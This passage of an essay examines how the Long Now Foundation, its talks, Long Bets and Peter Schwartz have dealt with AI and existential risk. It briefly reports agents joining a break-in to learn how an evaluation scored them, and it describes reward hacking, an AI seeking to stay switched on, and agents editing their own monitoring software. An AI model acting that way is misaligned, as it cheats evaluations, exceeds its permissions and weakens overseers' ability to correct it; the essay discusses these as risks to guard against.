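The foundation was much more willing to take sides on asteroids. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart (2004), in *The Asteroid Threat Over the Next 100,000 Years*, described impacts as a test that life on any planet has to pass. He thought humanity had the knowledge and ability to prevent them but not yet the will, and the next day he left for Washington to lobby Congress. Nine years later another former astronaut, Ed Lu (2013), presented a plan to find the dangerous asteroids first. Kelly called the talk one of the most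 important the series had hosted, and described the problem as "existential" and the solution as workable. Brand agreed about the talk's importance and asked readers to treat his summary as "a pitch to donate" to Lu's organisation, B612. B612 later gave up the space telescope central to Lu's plan.

Asteroids are an easy cause to support because nobody builds or profits from them. Synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from designed DNA, is closer to AI in this respect. In November 2008 the foundation hosted a debate between Drew Endy, a bioengineer, and Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, which campaigns on the risks of new technology. In Brand's summary, Endy wanted to make biology easy to engineer, partly because people learn how living things work by building them. An organism's DNA code could be uploaded, stored and downloaded like any other file. Thomas urged caution and, according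 to the technology think tank IEET (2008), pointed to the dangers of untested technology.

Endy and Thomas (2008) agreed on one policy, which was to keep commercial patents from dominating the field. Thomas thought patents would create an unjust monopoly, and Endy thought they would paralyse open research. But openness also spreads the ability to do harm, and safety may require restrictions that neither a monopolist nor an open-source enthusiast would choose. Advocates of open AI models face the same problem.

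The foundation invited the historian Richard Rhodes to speak about nuclear weapons in 2010. His talk shared its title with *The Twilight of the Bombs*, his book on nuclear arms since the Cold War and the prospects for abolishing them. The astronomer Martin Rees spoke in 2010 and 2019. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), he had given civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. Vinge, in his notes, referred readers to that book for the catastrophes he was leaving out.

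### How much of the programme was about danger?

The Long Now Foundation's *Seminar List View* has 285 entries for past events up to October 2024. Twenty of them belong to one event, a relay of nineteen conversations in 2010, so the list covers 266 events. The following count includes an event only if an informed reader could tell from its title that it concerned machine intelligence, the collapse of civilisation, human extinction, or something that could cause collapse or extinction. It excludes ordinary climate talks.

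| Subject | Events | Share of 266 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | 8 | 3.0% |
| Collapse, extinction and their causes | 10 | 3.8% |

The rule is crude. It includes Sam Harris's "The View from the End of the World", which was mostly about religion, and leaves out the Endy–Thomas debate and both of Rees's talks. Adding those three would bring the total to 21, or just under 8%. Far more events were devoted to cities, ecology, history and old films of San Francisco.

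The list does not include four of the best-known writers on existential risk: Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about uncontrolled AI since the early 2000s; and the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who wrote popular books on protecting the long-run future. Their names are also absent from the foundation's podcast notes from then until September 2026. So the series did not regularly host the people most associated with the subject, but it is unclear from the list whether Brand invited them or whether the foundation's members read their books. The field was still represented by Russell, one of its leading figures, and Rees, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. A regular listener would have heard the case for worrying about AI, though perhaps only on one or two evenings in twenty years.

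### The AI talks since 2025

AI has since become one of the main subjects. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the foundation held at least eight events that dealt with AI, equal to the title count for the previous 21 years.

Several of the talks were about creativity. The artist K Allado-McDowell, in notes published by the Long Now Foundation, described a decade of making books and operas with neural networks and saw promise even in the flood of cheap AI images, citing the Greek word *pharmakon*, which can mean both drug and cure. In *Inspired by Intelligence*, Kim Carson (2025), who had worked on AI in education at IBM, presented AI as a mirror in which people can rediscover their own creative abilities. The foundation's introduction to her talk calls AI "neither a threat nor a savior". But a metaphor doesn't show whether AI is a threat, which depends on what it can do and who controls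 it.

Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of technology, focused on power and resources. She traced a history from Renaissance perspective to AI image models and argued that technologies have long taken more from the world than they put back. For example, extracting the latex used to insulate early electrical cables devastated the forests it came from. Kelly asked what an AI that did not take more than it put back would look like.

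Other speakers asked what intelligence is. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, argued that life is a form of computation and grows more complex when separate organisms merge, so people are already part of the technologies they make. According to the Long Now Foundation, the mathematician Nina Miolane plotted the joint firing of a group of neurons and got a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. An artificial network trained on the same task produced the same shape. This suggests that some tasks lead brains and machines to similar solutions, but it doesn't show that they would have similar goals. In November 2026 *Entangled Intelligences* brought together scientists, actors and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier to explore intelligence from microbes to machines.

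The designer Indy Johar (2026) came closest to the foundation's standard of keeping options open. He argued for "civilizational optionality", meaning enough slack to keep several futures possible when shocks pile up. He spoke of AI mainly as reshaping labour and possibly helping people reason together.

Speakers do mention loss of control, but hardly ever as something to prevent. The philosopher Benjamin Bratton said in January 2025 that people will have to build the conditions for long-term adaptation artificially and won't be able to control what follows. He did not mind if intelligence continued beyond humans, and called the wider story "the happiest news possible". In *On Interdependence* (October 2026), the writer Baratunde Thurston and Agüera y Arcas discussed how to live alongside AI. Agüera y Arcas believed that people trade individual skills for collective abilities and benefit in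 the long run. Thurston replied that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck, and ended by asking who controls the loss of capabilities and agency.

Thurston asked the best question of the group, but it is about which people hold power. Russell's problem was that a machine might pursue a goal nobody wanted, in which case it hardly matters who owns it. None of the speakers since 2025 takes up that problem in the published accounts. The accounts are brief and may omit it, but the shift in emphasis away from control is clear enough, and it is odd that it happened just as the machines became much more capable.

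### Long Bets

In 2002 the foundation opened Long Bets, a public register where people can bet money on their predictions, which speakers at its talks don't have to do. Anyone can publish a prediction that will take at least two years to settle, with an argument for it. Someone who disagrees can bet against it, and the stakes go to a charity the winner chooses.

In the first bet, Mitchell Kapor, one of the foundation's early board members, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes the test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, if people questioning it in writing can't tell it from a human. Kurzweil took the other side, and each man staked $10,000. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three humans for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. The machine has to fool at least two of the judges, and its median rank for humanness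 must be at least as good as that of two of the three humans.

The deadline is three years away, but Kurzweil now looks the likelier winner. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a persona. Those conversations lasted only five minutes, which made the test much easier than the one in the bet. Kapor had argued that a machine without a body or human experience could not keep passing for human, while Kurzweil had expected engineers to copy the workings of the brain. Developers instead trained models on enormous amounts of human writing, which turned out to contain a great deal of that experience. But the bet is about imitation, so a machine could pass without anyone knowing whether it was safe.

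Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", such as a laboratory accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him for a stake of $400. Covid-19 harmed far more than a million people within six months, so the result depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory, which would make Rees right, or spread naturally from animals. In 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization found that most of the available evidence suggested that it came from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory leak.

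On that evidence Pinker has the better claim. But even a clear win for him would be a poor guide to the size of the danger, because 18 years is even shorter than the half-century without a world war that Schwartz had relied on. Even if the risk were an alarming 2% a year, the chance of escaping such a disaster from 2003 to 2020 would be about 70%.

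## Schwartz on AI and the foundation's influence on the AI risk debate, 2000–2026

Most of Schwartz's own statements about AI come from his business career. He chaired GBN until 2011 and then joined Salesforce, where he is chief futures officer and reports directly to the chief executive, Marc Benioff. Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service, and now AI agents that do some of that work, so he has a commercial reason to speak well of AI. He did so at length in *What are the greatest opportunities AI will deliver in our future?*, a company webcast. But he was just as hopeful in 2003, before he joined Salesforce, when he expected AIs to help people keep up with new knowledge.

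### What Schwartz has said about AI

In Inside CVC's *AI, Uncertainty, and the Future of Work*, a podcast interview that seems to be from 2025, Schwartz recalled telling Salesforce's researchers in about 2016 that the future was an AI assistant that would help people with almost anything. He made his best-known remark on AI's dangers at a Washington Post event in 2018, which NASA's *Living and Working Among Machines* (2018) dates to 20 March. According to Salesforce, he said there were "a lot of bad people to deal with before we get to bad robots."

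The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. Misuse by people may still do more harm overall, but Schwartz was wrong that we would have to deal with bad people before bad robots, because the robots arrived while people were still misusing AI.

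At the same event Schwartz predicted that self-driving vehicles would increase the need for truck drivers. He expected AI to drive the trucks on motorways and each driver to steer five of them by remote control through city streets. But if one person can handle five trucks, the number of drivers would rise only if the number of trucks grew more than fivefold.

Schwartz's argument about the "black box" problem was stronger. When a program rejects someone's mortgage application, the applicant wants to know why, and Schwartz said the answer gets harder to find as the program becomes more complex. He treated this as a question of fairness, but it is also a major part of the case for worrying about control. If people can't tell why a system refused a loan, they can't easily tell whether a more capable system is pursuing the goal its makers intended.

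*Technology has set us on a path toward one of two dystopian scenarios* (Schwartz, 2023) describes two bad futures. In one, public institutions keep failing and technology speeds their decline. In the other, governments take control of technology and use it to watch everyone. Schwartz hoped that business and government would cooperate to rebuild trust. The article came out seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and neither scenario involves machines that act against their makers' wishes. In August 2023 he talked for an hour and a half on the podcast Multiverses. The published description mentions the clock, Steven Spielberg and climate change but not AI, though he may well have discussed it.

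Schwartz discussed human extinction in Ipsos's *How AI can reduce the friction in work and life*, an interview probably from 2023 or 2024. When the interviewer asked whether it helped that AI developers were sounding alarms about their own work, he brought up Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War*, which he credited with making people think seriously about nuclear war and contributing to arms control. He said that pessimistic scenarios about the end of humanity, unlike those about bad business outcomes, are "not really planning scenarios. They're warnings". His own biggest worry was people spreading deliberate falsehoods.

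This seems to be his only public remark on AI and human extinction, and Kahn is an odd example because his book was full of planning. Kahn compared nuclear wars of different sizes and considered what a country could do beforehand to lose fewer people and recover sooner. People can also plan against AI disasters, using Schwartz's own method. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let AI agents change the software that monitors them. If the agents reliably do as they are told, full access saves some money. If they don't, it removes the company's best chance of noticing. Letting agents propose changes that a person must approve gives up a little money if the agents are reliable and helps a great deal if they aren't. As with the gas terminal, the managers don't need to know which future is more likely.

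In the 2025 interview Schwartz called AI the largest technological change of his lifetime. He appeared with Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce, who complained that talk of existential risk was scaring Europe away from AI. One of the hosts replied that the "Terminator" conversation was prudent. Schwartz then spoke about how much more willing Americans are to take risks, without addressing either point. He has not discussed loss of control in any of these interviews.

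Schwartz wanted developers to disclose how they train their systems and for what purpose, and he wanted rules for uses with large consequences, above all fake information. He thought regulators would probably make big mistakes if they tried to regulate the systems' internal mechanisms. That is reasonable advice for lawmakers, but disclosure has limits, because someone can know exactly how a developer trained a model and still not know what it will do. Schwartz expected a new profession of "trust accountants" to check training data and test whether AIs work properly. They would have to do much more testing than data checking.

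One of Schwartz's anecdotes shows how easy it is to trust AI systems too much. While writing a paper on moving an island to renewable energy, he gave the same data to three AI products and asked each for a plan. This saved him two days, and because the plans were similar, he felt fairly confident in them. But models that learned from much the same text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three engineers who worked separately. Schwartz was also better able than most users to check the answer, because he is an engineer who has done energy analysis for years.

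### Leaving the board

Schwartz stepped down as a voting member of the foundation's board at some point between 2024 and early 2026. ProPublica's *Long Now Foundation* lists him as a director in the tax filings for every year from 2013 to 2023, and the grants database Grantable lists him in the 2024 filing, working one unpaid hour a week. By February 2026 he was an emeritus member, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Long Now Foundation*.

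Hillis, Saffo and Dyson became emeritus members in the same period, so this looks like the retirement of a generation rather than a falling-out. The Long Now Foundation called it the first of what it hopes will be hundreds of generational transitions. Some of the retired directors, including Saffo and Dyson, now sit on an advisory body described in the foundation's *The Council*, but Schwartz does not.

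Schwartz's professional circle is still well represented on the foundation's board. The current chair, Mick Costigan, leads the futures team at Salesforce and moved to San Francisco in 2007 to work at GBN, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Mick Costigan*. He also spent a year working on AI policy at the World Economic Forum.

### Links to the debate on AI risk

People at the foundation knew many of those who wrote about dangerous technology, but this does not prove that the foundation influenced their work. A link is direct if someone in the debate consulted the foundation's members or used their ideas, and indirect if the contact came through another group. If two sets of ideas are only similar, there may be no link.

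The earliest direct link is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay that brought fears about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology to a wide audience. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that these technologies differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. Robots and engineered organisms might copy themselves, while a bomb goes off only once. Small groups might also one day need only knowledge to use these technologies, without the rare materials and large facilities that a bomb requires.

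Joy's alarm began in a hotel bar in 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil's next book quoted a passage saying that people might come to depend on machines so completely that switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy was disturbed to find that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and more disturbed that he saw some merit in it. He asked Hillis, a founder of the Long Now Foundation, whom he praised as a futurist who "thinks long-term". Over dinner, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

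Joy respected the foundation and consulted its co-chair, Hillis, but he did not get his argument there, and Hillis's answer was meant to calm him. It is also a poor answer to the essay. Joy argued that a series of small, sensible advances can add up to great danger, and Kaczynski's passage describes people drifting into dependence one convenient step at a time. In both cases, the trouble happens because people get used to each change. Hillis, however, was replying only to the idea of people merging with robots, where gradual change is more comforting.

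A second direct link is an essay by the writer Steven Johnson on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Johnson argued that people had never used their intelligence to solve a new kind of problem they expected only in the distant future. According to the Long Now Foundation, he emailed several of its founders to ask for precedents. Kelly suggested Dutch dykes planned for hundred-year floods and Japanese villages built with tsunamis in mind, but pointed out that floods and tsunamis recur, whereas superintelligence would be new. He said he knew of no law that had banned an invention before it appeared.

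Several countries banned the cloning of human babies before anyone had managed it, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had stationed one there. People who want limits on superintelligence therefore have better precedents than Kelly gave them.

Brand was more cautious. He told Johnson that defining potential long-term problems is a great public service but that "over-defining solutions early on is not", because some problems go away and others have solutions that nobody can imagine at the start. This is good advice when people can wait and correct their mistakes, but it is much less helpful for Johnson's subject, where people might not be able to correct the first serious mistake.

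Long Now Boston, a local group that shares the foundation's name and its practice of writing years with five digits, indirectly links the foundation to the AI risk debate. The group's *The Knife Edge of Value Alignment in AI* (2018) describes an evening with Richard Mallah and Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. They explained value alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people actually value.

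They described two ways an AI could go wrong. In the first, it adopts intermediate goals that would help with almost any task, such as staying switched on or gathering resources, and these bring it into conflict with people. In the second, known as reward hacking, it finds an unintended way to score well. For example, a robot rewarded for cleaning might pour dirt on the floor so that it has more to clean. Perry added that philosophers have argued about ethics for thousands of years, but AI now limits the time they have to find answers.

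This was a much fuller account of the control problem than the main foundation's recent talks have given. But the Future of Life Institute brought the ideas to a Long Now audience, so the influence ran toward Long Now. The same is true of Long Now Boston's *AI and Existential Risk*, a live podcast recording on 30 May 2026 with two ethicists from the University of Massachusetts Boston. The invitation asked, "Will AIs kill us all, or enable evil?", and people had already been arguing about both possibilities for decades.

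### Kelly and Hillis on machine intelligence

The founding board never agreed about AI. Kelly doubted that superintelligence was a coherent idea. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay for *Wired*, he argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator does sums faster than anyone, but neither is smarter than a person overall. He expected many kinds of machine mind, each good at different things. He also thought intelligence alone could not produce rapid progress, because experiments take time however clever the experimenter is.

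The last point is a good one, because a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years. But the argument about squirrels does not show that AI is safe. To take control from people, a machine would only need to be better than them at a fairly short list of things, such as planning, persuasion, research and breaking into computers. It could still be bad at finding acorns.

Hillis had told Joy that everyone would get used to the coming changes, but his later view was less reassuring. He came to think that people had already built something like superintelligence. In an essay for Brockman's book *Possible Minds* (2019), he compared AI to corporations and nation-states, which combine people and machines into something more capable than any single member and develop goals of their own that may not match those of the people who set them up.

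The comparison is useful because it makes the control problem familiar. A firm rewarded for quarterly profits may dump waste in a river even if most of its employees would rather keep the river clean. Courts, regulators and competition restrain firms, but only some of the time. Employees can also resist by leaking documents, refusing orders or resigning. An organisation staffed by copies of one AI might have no dissenters, so the restraints that work on Shell or Salesforce might work much less well on it.

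### The foundation's ethic and longtermism

Longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, has supplied much of the moral argument for work on existential risk. Lists of longtermist organisations sometimes include the Long Now Foundation, so readers can easily assume that longtermism grew out of the foundation, or the reverse.

The available evidence suggests that longtermism resembles the foundation's ideas but developed independently of them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), published twelve years before the foundation existed, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent all later generations. Parfit later supervised Ord's doctorate. Bostrom developed the argument in the early 2000s, and Nick Beckstead wrote a doctoral thesis on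 it in 2013. The word "longtermism" dates from 2017, according to *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. When MacAskill discussed how to define it in *'Longtermism'* (2019), he thanked Ord, Hilary Greaves and Matthew van der Merwe. No debt to the foundation has come to light in the work of Bostrom, Ord or MacAskill, though one of them may have mentioned it somewhere.

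The foundation's approach and strong longtermism also lead to different decisions. The foundation wants to keep options open and look after institutions that can last. It is now planning a "10,000-year library", which would include books, meeting places and people whom visitors could "check out". In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill rank actions by their expected effect on the very long-run future and treat short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers".

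The length of the future matters a great deal to that ranking. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by more than ten million years. If the future could last a billion years, and every year of it is worth the same, the sum is

0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000,000 years.

If the future lasted only the 10,000 years the foundation considers, the same cut in risk would be worth a delay of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 years. Schwartz's timescale, though very long by the standards of business planning, is a tiny fraction of Bostrom's.

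The foundation has no way to decide whether a million dollars would do more good in a library or in AI safety research. A longtermist can at least attempt the comparison, but has to guess how much the research would reduce the risk, which the foundation's approach doesn't require. If the guess is wrong by a factor of a thousand, so is the answer. MacAskill allowed for this uncertainty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he recommended building up options and learning more, which is close to the foundation's own standard.

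Longtermists also face the question Schwartz put to futurists, which is whether anybody did something better as a result. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asks why longtermism has not yet produced a promising, practical intervention that is new since 2017. The novelty requirement is too strict, because people were already working on AI safety by then, and a moral theory can be useful by directing money and talent to an existing idea. But the question is fair for a movement that has produced so many books and papers.

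### Is a 10,000-year frame too patient for AI?

Many AI researchers expect the decisive changes within years. GZERO Media's *AI superintelligence is coming. Should we be worried?* features Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies race to build superintelligence and may lose control of it. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI is roughly an AI that can do the mental work a typical person can. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a later date, a median of 2040 for full automation, in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). Even 2040 is less than 20 years away, and most of GBN's members had treated 20 years as the deep future.

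The objection is that a 10,000-year frame encourages patience when there is no time for it. The foundation does sometimes encourage patience. When it announced its new leaders, it wrote that problems that seem impossible within one lifetime become conceivable on a longer timescale. That is true of restoring a forest, because the next generation can continue the work, but not of any problem with a deadline. If people lose control of AI in the 2030s, work done in the 2130s will come too late.

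The usual reply is that near-term decisions matter more when their consequences last longer. If a choice made in the next five years could permanently end human control of the future, the foundation's long-term view gives a reason to hurry, because the losses of four hundred later generations count in addition to those of people alive now.

The reply is correct, but it applies only to choices whose effects last. Most effects fade, and hardly anyone today is better or worse off because of a particular grain tax in Babylon, but extinction or a permanent loss of control would not fade. Someone who holds the long view still has to work out which decisions are irreversible and how soon they will come, as the survival calculation for Schwartz's 2003 lecture showed. Choosing a 10,000-year horizon doesn't settle those questions. Schwartz proposed that figure and still worried mainly about fake information,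 while Costigan expects the next 25 years to be "pivotal" for civilisation.

The standard of keeping options open is more helpful here than the time frame, because it means being most careful about steps that can't be undone. A government applying it to AI would keep enough trained people to run the power grid without AI, even when the machines do the job better and the staff look like a waste of money. Otherwise the country could end up in the position that frightened Joy, where nobody has decided to hand over control but switching the machines off is no longer a real choice.
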